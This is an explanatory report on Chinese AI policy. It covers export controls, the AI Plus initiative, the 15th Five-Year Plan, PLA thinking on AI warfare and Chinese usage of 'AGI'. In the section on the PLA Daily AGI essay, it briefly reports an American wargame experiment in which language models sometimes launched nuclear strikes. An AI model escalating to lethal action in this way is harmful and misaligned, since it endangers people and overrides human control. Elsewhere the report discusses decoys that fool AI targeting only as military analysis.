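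Parts of the draft seem to respond to Mythos. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. Mythos had made these abilities a major topic that year, though any government might worry about them. The commerce ministry came close to admitting that it had followed foreign examples. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) (roughly, "Commerce ministry spokesperson answers questions on revising the export catalogue"), the spokesperson says that all the major economies have such controls and that China consulted international practice. The spokesperson also says that the revision is routine, because the ministry has updated the catalogue repeatedly since 2001, and that it doesn't target any country.

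On the main point, the draft does the reverse of the June order. Washington stopped foreigners from using the models, while the Chinese draft would let them go on using listed models over the internet through an application programming interface. It would restrict companies that install those models on computers abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes this distinction. Chinese labs earn a growing share of their revenue from foreign use over the internet.

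The Chinese draft looks more like an older American policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule, later abandoned by its successor, that restricted exports of a model's trained parameters. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, exempted models that anyone could already download, and eased the restrictions for companies based in allied countries. The Chinese draft also has a size threshold, though it is measured in parameters, and it also exempts technology that is already public. It would also give extra help to exports for certain joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other countries founded in July, according to the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*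 (roughly, "Commerce ministry explains the revised export catalogue").

That is more overlap than the 2017 plan had with the Obama reports, and Chinese officials had good reason to study a rule aimed largely at their own country. But the overlap could have arisen independently, because any government that wants to control AI models has to decide which ones to restrict, and it gains nothing by restricting files already on the internet. Without a drafter's account, the fair conclusion is that China responded to American events with a Chinese legal instrument and probably borrowed some American ideas about how to use it.

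The alarm over Mythos had little visible effect on what Chinese companies could release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that both apparently did so without close official scrutiny. Lab leaders told Graylin in July that nobody in government was pressing them to stop publishing their models' parameters. Graylin thought that the labs might not know about the proposed limits, that the government might be divided over them, or that they might be narrower than reported. The October draft supports the last explanation, since it promises nearly automatic approval for open-source releases.

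Nobody knows what Beijing will do when a Chinese lab has a model that can do what Mythos did. In July, ChinaTalk's writers each estimated the odds of an ordinary release, secrecy, and a staged release starting with ministries and trusted companies. Of the four whose estimates are clear, three ranked a staged release first or tied for first, at 45 to 65 percent, and the fourth thought secrecy most likely. A staged release would follow the American example most closely, because it is how Anthropic handled Mythos.

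### Does China's own confidence explain more?

Singer and Sheehan offer an alternative to the view that China imitates American policy. They argue that China's leaders loosen controls on AI companies and use the technology for growth when they feel technologically weak, and tighten controls when they feel strong. In their account, the economy also matters, because a government can more easily risk hurting an industry when growth is healthy. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

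| Period | China's view of its AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go Era, 2017 to early 2020 | Behind and catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| Crackdown Era, 2020 to late 2022 | Roughly level with America, ahead in some areas | Growth of 2.3 percent in 2020 and 8.4 percent in 2021 | Large fines, investigations, rules on algorithms and synthetic media |
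| Catch-Up Era, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules for generative AI, no comprehensive law |
| Crossroads Era, from early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek | Weak | AI Plus, but also labeling rules and tighter control of researchers |

This theory explains the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 much better than imitation does. The government blocked the financial company Ant Group's share listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. No American event prompted this. Xi was campaigning against inequality in the technology industry, the Party was preparing for its hundredth anniversary, and officials believed that Chinese AI was strong enough to withstand the crackdown.

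The 2023 rules also fit the theory, with a delay. If the leadership's confidence determined policy directly, the Cyberspace Administration would not have published such a strict draft five months after ChatGPT. But the theory describes the leadership's mood. An agency whose job is to control content presumably keeps doing so until someone stops it, so it can take months to catch up with that mood.

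China's confidence explains less about its chip policy. China pursued self-reliance when it felt weak in 2018, strong in 2021, and weak again after 2022. American sanctions better explain why the effort became more urgent. Confidence also doesn't explain the safety commitments, which came out around the same time as DeepSeek's R1. Sixteen companies must have begun drafting them before R1 could have raised confidence, and their content came from the Seoul AI summit.

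Mythos is the hardest case for the theory. A powerful American model should have made Beijing feel weak and therefore permissive, yet the ministry proposed new controls. One possible explanation is that the controls apply to technology leaving the country, while developers inside China stayed almost as free as before. That would fit a government that thinks its companies are behind but have something worth stealing. Another is that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had restored Beijing's confidence by the summer. Both are plausible, and the theory is weak here because nobody measures the leadership's confidence directly, which makes it easy to infer that confidence from the policies it is supposed to explain.

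The record is also short. Until 2025, confidence and growth were aligned whenever policy changed direction, so it's hard to say which mattered more. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that the current period is the first in which the two have diverged, and that this makes Beijing's next moves harder to predict.

Even on Singer and Sheehan's account, American companies have a large influence on how China sees itself. ChatGPT ended the second period. DeepSeek's R1 began the fourth because it came close to the best American models, the standard by which Chinese officials and everyone else judged it. Only the turn toward control in 2020 had mainly domestic causes. If Singer and Sheehan are right, and if Chinese leaders have noticed that the American lead grew again in late 2026, the next rules for developers inside China will probably be looser.

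## Which Chinese AI policies have no American model?

China's early AI rules and its later AI Plus policy are the hardest to explain as imitation. Regulators wrote binding rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media before ChatGPT came out, when no American federal law governed how companies used either. Three years later the State Council issued AI Plus, which has different goals for AI than American policy does.

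### Rules for algorithms and synthetic media

Recommendation algorithms decide what each user of an app sees. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, traces the Party's concern about them to Toutiao, a news app whose software picked stories for each reader. This threatened the Party's power to set a single narrative and choose which news people saw. By the early 2020s, algorithms on Toutiao and other apps were selecting news, entertainment and products for hundreds of millions of people.

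The algorithm rules took effect in March 2022, and DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) translates the final text. Platforms must let users switch off personalized recommendations, and they may not use what they know about customers to charge some of them unreasonably more. Companies that dispatch workers by algorithm must protect those workers' pay and rest. Platforms must also promote mainstream values and "positive energy," a Party phrase for uplifting and loyal content.

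The same rules created the registry that regulators later adapted for chatbots. A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilize people has to register within ten working days of launching it. The company tells the Cyberspace Administration the algorithm's type and purpose and submits its own assessment of the algorithm's risks. The public sees only part of the filing. Sheehan and Du (2022) count the registry among the world's earliest experiments in showing regulators how algorithms work.

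The rules on synthetic media, which Chinese law calls "deep synthesis," took effect in January 2023. Providers must label what their software generates, check users' real names, and get approval for some applications. The Party feared that fabricated footage would pass for real. Regulators expanded the labeling requirement in March 2025, and since that September services have had to put a visible notice on AI-generated content and a hidden tag in its metadata.

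Singer and Sheehan think the algorithm rules got platforms to add the off switch, but that many provisions in both sets of rules, including the one on positive energy, are too vague to enforce. The rules may have mattered more as training for the regulators, who learned what to ask companies for and which demands were technically feasible.

### Did anyone else have these ideas first?

The United States had no comparable federal rules before China did, though members of Congress had proposed some. One 2019 bill would have required large platforms to offer a feed that didn't depend on personal data, and another would have required labels on deepfakes, but neither passed. Chinese drafters could have read these bills, but they also had precedents at home. A 2018 Chinese law required online shops to offer search results that weren't tailored to the customer, and a November 2019 rule required video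 services to label deepfakes.

If the drafters borrowed, Europe is a more likely source than the United States. The European Commission proposed an option for recommendations without profiling in December 2020 and deepfake labels in April 2021, in both cases before China published its own draft. Neither the EU nor the US government had proposed anything like the duty to spread "positive energy." That duty, and a registry built around services that can influence public opinion, were natural steps for a government that already supervised what people read online.

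Deepfakes, which China's synthetic media rules cover, first spread on the American website Reddit in 2017. That explains why China, like every other country, had a problem to regulate, but not why it wrote the rules it did.

### How AI Plus works

AI Plus takes its name and method from Internet Plus, the 2015 program that encouraged old industries such as restaurants and taxis to move online. AI was only eleventh on that program's list, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

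The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is addressed to every province and ministry. It names six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The suggested uses include crop breeding, factory design, virtual teachers, medical diagnosis, elder care, disaster warnings and research in philosophy. It then lists what these uses will need, including better datasets, shared computing power, open-source projects and test sites. It sets no budget. The final paragraph tells regions and departments to adapt the program to local conditions, run pilots and spread what works.

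In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan calls this method "call-and-response." It relies on ambitious officials to turn a signal from Beijing into projects, and companies and investors then follow the subsidies. After the 2017 plan, a district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people on camera, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund.

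Ministries responded to AI Plus with plans for their own sectors. The planning agency and the energy regulator published one for energy within about two weeks. The manufacturing plan, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises and for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models. The Ministry of Education published its *"AI + Education" Action Plan* in April 2026.

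Officials can count 1,000 enterprises, but the main AI Plus targets are much less clearly defined. They call for a 70 percent "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks for its user) by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but the document doesn't specify what these are percentages of. Zhang reads them as the share of the country that will have adopted such products, while Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, reads them as a share of large parts of the economy. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with backgrounds in law or policy, whether the targets covered only the six fields or the whole economy. They gave different answers, and most said the text was unclear.

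The State Council's examples of smart devices include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and wearables. On a generous count, people replacing their phones could by itself take China a long way toward the 90 percent target. American politicians who cite the target as a plan to run nearly the whole economy on AI would be reading too much into it. Sheehan considers such targets "more gestural than actual."

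### How AI Plus compares with the American plan

Trump called for the American AI Action Plan in an executive order he signed in his first days back in office. The American and Chinese plans overlap on open source and scientific data but differ on most other things.

| | AI Plus | American AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Transform China's economy and society | "Unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" |
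| Who leads | The planning agency coordinates ministries and provinces | White House science office, Trump's AI adviser and the National Security Advisor |
| Mentions of "national security" | 1 | 24 |
| Jobs | Automate some services, assess the risk to employment, retrain workers | Train electricians and other technicians for data centers, study AI's effects on work, retrain workers |
| Abroad | UN-led governance and help for poorer countries | Export American chips, models and standards to allies |

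Zhang concludes that AI Plus measures China against itself, while the American plan uses China as the benchmark. AI Plus mentions national security once, alongside policing, disaster prevention and internet control, and doesn't mention the military. Zhang doesn't take this to mean that Beijing ignores the contest with Washington, since a document about the domestic economy is a poor place to look for Beijing's views on it.

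Martin Chorzempa sees more similarity. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short essays by specialists, he points out that both governments want to speed up AI development, favor open models despite the risks, and treat AI as crucial to strategic competition. For the last point, he quotes the Five-Year Plan on winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition." However, in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, those words appear in an opening chapter about China's development as a whole. The competitive language in the chapter on AI Plus is about using AI, with the aim of seizing "strategic advantages in AI industrial applications."

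Neither plan is a law. The American plan is a list of recommendations that federal agencies still have to negotiate over. AI Plus will probably lead to more projects because it reaches far more officials, but its vaguer instructions will make it harder to tell whether those projects achieved what Beijing wanted.

### The Five-Year Plan and the problems behind it

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. It repeats the six fields of AI Plus and adds support for the computing they require. Governments are to buy computing services, and smaller companies are to get them more cheaply. The plan also calls for a stronger algorithm registry, so the 2022 rules remain part of the system.

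The plan sets a target for the core digital industries to grow from 10.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. The target is "anticipatory," unlike the plan's binding targets for grain and carbon emissions. Yan (2026), in *15th Five-Year Plan*, an explainer for China Daily, reports that AI-related industries should exceed 10 trillion yuan during the plan period. The 2017 plan, issued long before ChatGPT, set the same figure for 2030.

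The plan says that "the contradiction between strong supply and weak demand is acute," and acknowledges pressure on jobs and incomes, heavy local government debt, and new difficulties from the population's changing age structure. AI is supposed to help with several of these problems. To raise demand, the plan promotes AI phones, robots and companion apps, along with "experience centers" where people can presumably try them. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* describes the program as a new engine of growth for a country whose workforce is shrinking. The plan would put robots into jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, while AI Plus adds AI for elder care and farm machinery for a countryside that is losing people.

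Many of these policies put manufacturing first. The government wants to keep factories' share of the economy at an "appropriate level," and AI offers a way to do that with fewer workers. China also has an advantage here because its engineers can test a robot in a nearby factory and quickly improve it.

These aims conflict. China expects a long-run labor shortage, but youth unemployment was above 17 percent when AI Plus came out, and the program encourages automated services in finance, law and logistics. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan had already protested against Baidu's robotaxis. AI Plus is the highest-level Chinese document Sheehan knows of that directly addresses AI unemployment, and it does so in one sentence. The Five-Year Plan goes a little further, calling for surveys of AI's effect on employment and help for workers who must change jobs. Zhang doubts that Beijing would protect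 jobs at the expense of growth, because state companies laid off 34 million workers between 1995 and 2001 and the government persisted despite serious unrest.

China would have an aging population and weak demand whatever Washington did, but America has influenced how Beijing addresses these problems. The previous Five-Year Plan predated both the 2022 chip controls and ChatGPT, and Paul Triolo finds the new one much more concerned with bottlenecks and control of critical technologies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says the new plan seeks to pool computing power because of the chip shortage. Beijing also would not have planned for AI agents throughout the economy without the large language models that American companies had made famous. The purpose and method of AI Plus are therefore Chinese, but it relies on a technology whose importance China learned partly from America.

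### What has AI Plus achieved?

By December 2025, 602 million people in China had used generative AI, well over twice as many as a year earlier, according to official figures in China Innovation Watch (2026), a newsletter. That was 42.8 percent of the population, compared with 54.6 percent in the United States. AI Plus was only four months old at the time, so it can't have caused most of this growth.

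Figures for industry are more impressive but less believable. The planning agency cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI penetration in Chinese industry rose from 9.6 to 47.5 percent in one year. Companies can't have rebuilt production that quickly, but many could have tried an AI tool somewhere. Earlier in 2025, state companies and local governments had rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. A few months later, the results were described as "shallow, narrow, and slow" in an account that Sheehan cites.

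Robotaxis are a clearer success. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in the DigiChina collection, counts more than 20 Chinese cities with robotaxis and six American cities that allow them commercially, although American companies began experimenting years earlier. She credits a system in which the government can change laws, issue permits and run local trials at the same time once it decides that an industry matters.

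Singer and Sheehan predicted in September 2025 that AI Plus would fall short, mainly for lack of money. Private investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and local governments had lost much of their income from land sales. AI is also harder to install than the payment and delivery apps of the Internet Plus years. A hospital, in Singer's example, needs months or years to fit AI into its medical procedures and existing systems.

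Funding has since improved. In March 2026 Triolo reported that some major banks were aiming for about 30 percent growth in loans to innovative companies, and that several Chinese AI and chip companies had sold shares to the public. This weakens the prediction but doesn't help with the hospital's problem.

Call-and-response also produces duplication. Schaefer describes local governments racing to build data centers to meet regional targets, often without considering the power supply or whether anyone needed the computing. The resulting small, scattered data centers compete for the same scarce chips and use them less efficiently than the big cloud companies do. When AI Plus came out, an official of the planning agency warned against "herd-like behavior" and too much emphasis on hardware, a month after Xi had complained about provinces all choosing the same industries. The Five-Year Plan is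 meant to give the central government more say over where data centers go.

Sheehan thinks that Internet Plus and the 2017 plan sped up the industries they targeted despite producing many useless projects, so some waste may be worthwhile. But local governments had more money to spend then.

### Has Washington borrowed from Beijing?

In 2023 a Chinese company needed the state's permission to release a chatbot to the public. The Cyberspace Administration blocked wide releases for the first eight months of that year, then made companies wait months for what Sheehan calls a de facto license. It began moving toward simpler registration in 2024.

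The United States has since moved the other way. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the government has created one in practice through export controls and requests to companies.

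The American policy resembles the Chinese system, but there is no evidence that American officials copied it. None is known to have cited the Chinese system as a model, and the policy has an American precedent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test major models before release. The two governments also look for different dangers. Chinese regulators mainly check whether a model gives acceptable answers on politically sensitive subjects, while American officials have mostly worried about national security threats such as cyberattacks.

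The American AI Action Plan offers better evidence of Chinese influence. Its call for "leading open models founded on American values" came six months after DeepSeek's success. If Zhang is right that DeepSeek prompted this call, the American policy is derivative.

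## Does the Chinese military take its ideas about AI from the United States?

China's civilian AI policy had several foreign and domestic sources, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed force of the Communist Party, has watched the United States above all other countries. Charles Hooper, a retired American general and former defense attaché, told a Carnegie Endowment audience that PLA officers were "careful and meticulous students" of the American way of war, who collected everything public and whatever their spies could find. The PLA might study the United States this closely to imitate it or to learn how to defeat it.

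### What is intelligentized warfare?

Chinese military writers divide modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gave armies tanks, aircraft and other machines. Informatization links those machines through computer networks, so that commanders can share information and strike precisely. Intelligentization adds AI, which Chinese officers expect to lead to a new kind of war, "intelligentized warfare." Xi told the Party Congress in October 2017 that the PLA should speed up intelligentization. Bresnick (2024) reports in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that by mid-2024 the PLA had still published no official account of how it would fight such a war, and considers the vagueness deliberate.

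The idea that war develops in stages is older than the Chinese military's interest in AI. Chinese theorists believe that each era has a prevailing "form of war" that armies must prepare for. As War on the Rocks points out, China announced in a 2002 defense white paper that war was becoming informatized, and made a very similar forecast about intelligentized war in the 2019 edition.

But the PLA often concluded from American wars that a new form of war had arrived. According to Kumar's *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* (2026), Beijing learned from the 1991 Gulf War that its weapons, many reverse-engineered from Soviet designs, were obsolete. The 2003 Iraq War then pushed the PLA to make its services fight together.

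### Which American programs did Chinese officers study?

Chinese military interest in AI grew rapidly after Chuck Hagel, the US defense secretary, announced what became known as the Third Offset Strategy in November 2014. An offset is a technological advantage that makes up for an opponent's strength. America's first was nuclear weapons, and its second was the precision weapons, sensors and stealth aircraft it developed late in the Cold War. The third was to use AI, robotics and autonomous systems to stay ahead of China and Russia.

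CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) reports that Chinese government bodies routinely translated and analyzed American reports on AI. But not all Chinese specialists admired what they read. Wood's *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”* (2016) cites a professor who dismissed the strategy as "Cold War thinking" and two others who pointed out that it would be expensive and that the technology would spread easily. *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* describes analysts who thought it was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, or a hoax to hide American weaknesses.

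AlphaGo's victories in 2016 made a stronger impression. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, found that they prompted high-level PLA seminars, and that Chinese strategists compared a Go player to a commander planning a campaign. These strategists also studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s program of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Deep Green was meant to generate possible courses of action and predict their results, so that an American commander could decide faster than the enemy. Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University who designed its first large computer wargaming system, wrote in 2016 that AlphaGo and Deep Green had both been an inspiration.

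The borrowing is clearest in vocabulary. Chinese writers adopted the "OODA loop," the American colonel John Boyd's name for the cycle in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. They also adopted the distinction between a human "in the loop," who takes part in each decision, and one "on the loop," who supervises and keeps the final say. The distinction even appears in a Chinese patent for controlling several drones at once. Kania judged that Chinese writers had taken most of their terms for teamwork between people and machines from American texts, without necessarily defining them clearly. The projects the PLA was funding also matched American priorities fairly closely.

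Chinese writers mostly added ideas about command. Some predicted a battlefield "singularity," a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds and commanders can only supervise. Western futurists had already made the word popular, but the Pentagon at the time was stressing the value of human intuition. The Chinese emphasis comes from the PLA's own circumstances. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, so it depends heavily on simulations and wargames. Its leaders also hesitate to let junior officers make decisions. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) write in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA sees software that advises commanders as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps.

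Kania thought in 2017 that the PLA might be more willing than the American military to take humans out of the loop. The PLA's publications so far show little sign of this. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) reports that human control is still the PLA's baseline and that its commanders practice spotting and overruling bad advice from their own AI.

The evidence on Project Maven is thinner. The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone footage. It led to the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to combine intelligence and choose targets, including in the 2026 war against Iran. Breaking Defense's *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) reports that theorists at China's National University of Defense Technology studied that use and concluded that AI belongs in every part of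 an operation, from sorting intelligence to planning routes. Kuang Lasheng, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, gave the software less credit and emphasized the years of spying and mapping people's daily routines that had supplied its data.

Before the war, researchers at a PLA missile forces university had described a similar system that would combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals. They may have learned from Maven's earlier years. But any army with that many sensors would want to combine their data, so the resemblance doesn't show that China was copying Maven.

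### What do 140 Chinese articles show?

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, tries to measure America's place in Chinese writing on military AI. It covers every article in CNKI, China's largest academic database, whose title contains the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military." The search produced 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totaling more than 800,000 characters. The study combines a reading of all the articles with word counts by software. Most of the articles' authors worked at Chinese military institutes, universities or companies.

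Nearly all of them valued AI highly, expected it to change war profoundly, and wanted China to hurry. The most cited and downloaded article, which Hu co-wrote, explained how AlphaGo worked and what similar programs might do for commanders. Two dissenters, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder." This imbalance comes partly from the search, because people who write articles about AI and the military tend to be enthusiasts.

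These writers most feared being left behind. Hu argued that an army could catch up in mechanization by buying equipment and in informatization by patient work, but that in intelligentization "war may not give you time to catch up." Wang Li, who worked for a state-owned defense electronics company, believed that Washington was deliberately trying to widen the gap.

Chinese experts writing about military AI thought China was doing well in civilian AI but "relatively lagging behind" in military uses. Some also put it behind Israel and Russia in practical applications. Chinese experts who openly criticize the PLA can damage their careers, which makes these admissions more believable, but an engineer who wants funding has a reason to say that China is behind. Senior officers seem to share the concern, since NBR's *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals* reports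 that PLA leaders foresee decades of work before they have a modern, world-class military.

Of the 140 articles, 90 mention the United States, and they mention it more often than all other countries combined. The Lancaster study concludes that America is both China's benchmark and its role model. The word counts are much better evidence for a benchmark than for a role model, because officers looking for American weaknesses would mention America just as often. The study also treats the 2017 plan as an imitation of the Obama reports, but it cites the Foreign Policy article for the similarities, and that article's case for copying was weak.

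Bresnick searched the same database for 2020 to 2022, so the two studies may share some articles and aren't fully independent. Bresnick read 130 articles and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. The writers also worried about trailing the United States. They complained about poor military data, inadequate sensors and weak testing, and many distrusted AI that might hit friendly troops or escalate a conflict.

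The studies differ on what the Chinese authors wanted. The Lancaster study finds them focused on catching up, while Bresnick finds that they saw AI as a chance to catch up or even pull ahead. Chinese generals have expressed both aims. In 2018 Major General Ding Xiangrong described the goal as narrowing the gap with the most advanced militaries. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the military's science and technology commission, spoke of overtaking a rival on a bend, a phrase from motor racing.

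### The PLA Daily essay on AGI

In January 2025 Hu and a colleague, Rong Ming, published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper. It filled a page and has since appeared in English. The essay gives the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* once and then uses the English letters "AGI," which an editor's note defines as human-level intelligence, so the term clearly doesn't mean general-purpose AI here.

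Hu and Rong expect AGI to speed up science itself, rather than only improve existing weapons, and to change war far more than mechanization or informatization did. They doubt that it would bring peace. Better intelligence might prevent some miscalculations, but AGI is hard to understand and nobody has experience with it, so it would create new uncertainties. It might also make leaders overconfident. If AGI favors the attacker, the best defense may be to strike first, which would make war more likely.

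Hu and Rong also see a dilemma in deterrence. A country that lets AGI fire weapons trusts a machine with human lives, but one that refuses loses much of its power to frighten an enemy. They ask whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and insist that AI must stay under human control. They end by urging readers to learn how to work with AGI and to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy that has it.

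Many of these worries came from abroad. The essay cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on control, the historian Yuval Noah Harari on machines that tell stories, and an American experiment in which language models sometimes launched nuclear strikes in wargames. Hinton is British-Canadian and Harari is Israeli, so "Western" describes these sources more accurately than "American," as it does for civilian safety ideas.

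The essay is good evidence that a senior PLA thinker takes AGI seriously and can say so in public. Hu was a major general and taught at the academy that trains China's top commanders, and PLA Daily's editors check that articles fit Party and military positions. But passing that check doesn't make an article policy or doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should organize, train and fight. The essay appeared on page 7, in a discussion section, and much of it consists of questions. It contains no orders and mentions no program or budget. It doesn't seem to have started a wider debate either, since later PLA writing on AI has mostly dealt with practical matters such as procurement and using DeepSeek's models.

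### Copying a rival or looking for its weaknesses?

If the PLA copies the American military because it sees that military as the standard, its purchases and training should resemble American ones from a few years earlier. It would build its own versions of American systems and neglect whatever the Americans neglect. If the PLA instead studies the American military to find weaknesses, it should spend money on defeating American systems, including ones it doesn't want to own, and be at least as interested in American failures as in American successes.

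Purchasing records are a better test of this than essays, because they show what the military is willing to pay for. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some fit the first prediction, such as requests for software that would merge intelligence from several sources, much as Maven does. But the requests particularly emphasized countering American strengths, and many were for better ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counteract American space systems. Most requests involved small sums and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably for experiments. The data don't include secret purchases.

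The PLA's training also fits the second prediction. In one exercise in the Gobi Desert, the Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue side's AI-assisted targeting mistook the decoys for real targets. When Blue fired, it gave away its positions and lost more than half of its fire units. Defense One connects the exercise to what the PLA calls "counter-AI warfare," which means corrupting an enemy's data, exploiting flaws in its algorithms, and destroying or overloading its computers.

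The United States is not the only influence on the Chinese military's thinking. Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on the PLA, told the South China Morning Post that the war in Ukraine was one "wake-up call" for the Chinese military and that the other was "hellscape," an American proposal to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones if China attacks.

The PLA has also long looked for weaknesses in American forces, and since the 1990s it has developed what it calls "trump card" weapons to target them. A more recent example, from CNAS, is China's investment in cheap unmanned submarines, which could threaten American aircraft carriers for much less than the carriers cost to build. But China has built carriers too, so it sometimes develops both the same weapons as the United States and weapons to counter them.

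Chinese commentators on the Iran war paid close attention to American problems. Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei of the Academy of Military Science noted that Iran's cheap drones used up interceptors that cost far more. Other PLA theorists pointed out that old or deceptive data can ruin AI-assisted targeting. Researchers at the National Defense University listed data centers among the targets whose loss would weaken a modern military.

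Yet Breaking Defense also found that Chinese researchers mostly took the war as proof that the PLA was already on the right track. ISW's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that the PLA's heavy investment in AI-enabled swarms and large reconnaissance drones is probably skewing the lessons it draws from foreign wars. If so, American events influence the PLA less than the volume of Chinese writing about them suggests.

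Chinese officers think about AI in command largely in American terms, so the prediction that China copies the United States holds up well for concepts. The evidence on purchases and training better fits the prediction that China looks for American weaknesses. That search is also derivative, because a program to find American submarines would make no sense without an American navy, but China is reacting to America rather than imitating it.

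## Is China trying to build artificial general intelligence?

Several leading Chinese labs say they are trying to build AGI, and the state supports at least one institute that exists for that purpose. There is much less evidence that the government itself is trying to reach AGI soon, or before the United States does. The PLA Daily essay shows that a senior military thinker takes AGI seriously, but it isn't policy.

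Use of the label "AGI" in China is, by itself, little evidence of an effort to build it. Shanghai has a bar called AGI Bar. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes Way to AGI, a website whose community claims 8 million members. Only two of its hundreds of documents discuss AGI as a concept. The others cover topics from comparing chips to making money from chatbots. Qian says that people who want to know how seriously China takes AGI should first define AGI and specify which people in China they mean.

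### One term, two readings

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. The term can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. If China's most senior leaders meant AGI, they had endorsed building machines that match people at most intellectual tasks. Otherwise, they had noticed ChatGPT and wanted Chinese companies to make systems like it.

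A couple of months later, an op-ed in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, favored the second reading. It referred to the Politburo meeting and used the term to mean AI that can do many tasks, as opposed to specialized AI. ChinaTalk notes that Party media usually clarify big announcements this way.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, think people make too much of the ambiguity. They told Kuo, who interviewed them for The Diplomat, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They also point out that Ben Goertzel popularized "AGI" in the early 2000s and that a colleague of his, Pei Wang, proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. Hannas and Chang conclude that both countries are "talking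 the same endgame." Their research is good evidence of what Chinese AI specialists mean but weaker evidence of what politicians mean, because politicians can pick up a scientific term without its original meaning, as the op-ed suggests they did in 2023.

Reading *tongyong rengong zhineng* as "general-purpose AI" is harder to defend for the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The plan encourages work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI (robots and other physical machines) and swarm intelligence, then calls on the country to "explore development paths" for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The next sentence promotes general-purpose large models, using a different term, *tongyong da moxing*. Qian concludes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the two terms refer to separate things. The word "explore" supports this, because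 hundreds of millions of Chinese people were already using general-purpose AI and the government had no need to look for a path to it. The term might still mean something more capable than today's models but short of human level, since the sentence doesn't define it.

Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. According to Qian, Beijing had used the same Chinese term in 2017, so the sentence is the first only if those earlier uses meant general-purpose AI. Trivium suggests the wording is cautious because Beijing may doubt that scaling, or training ever larger models on more data and chips, is the only route to more general AI, or because it may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

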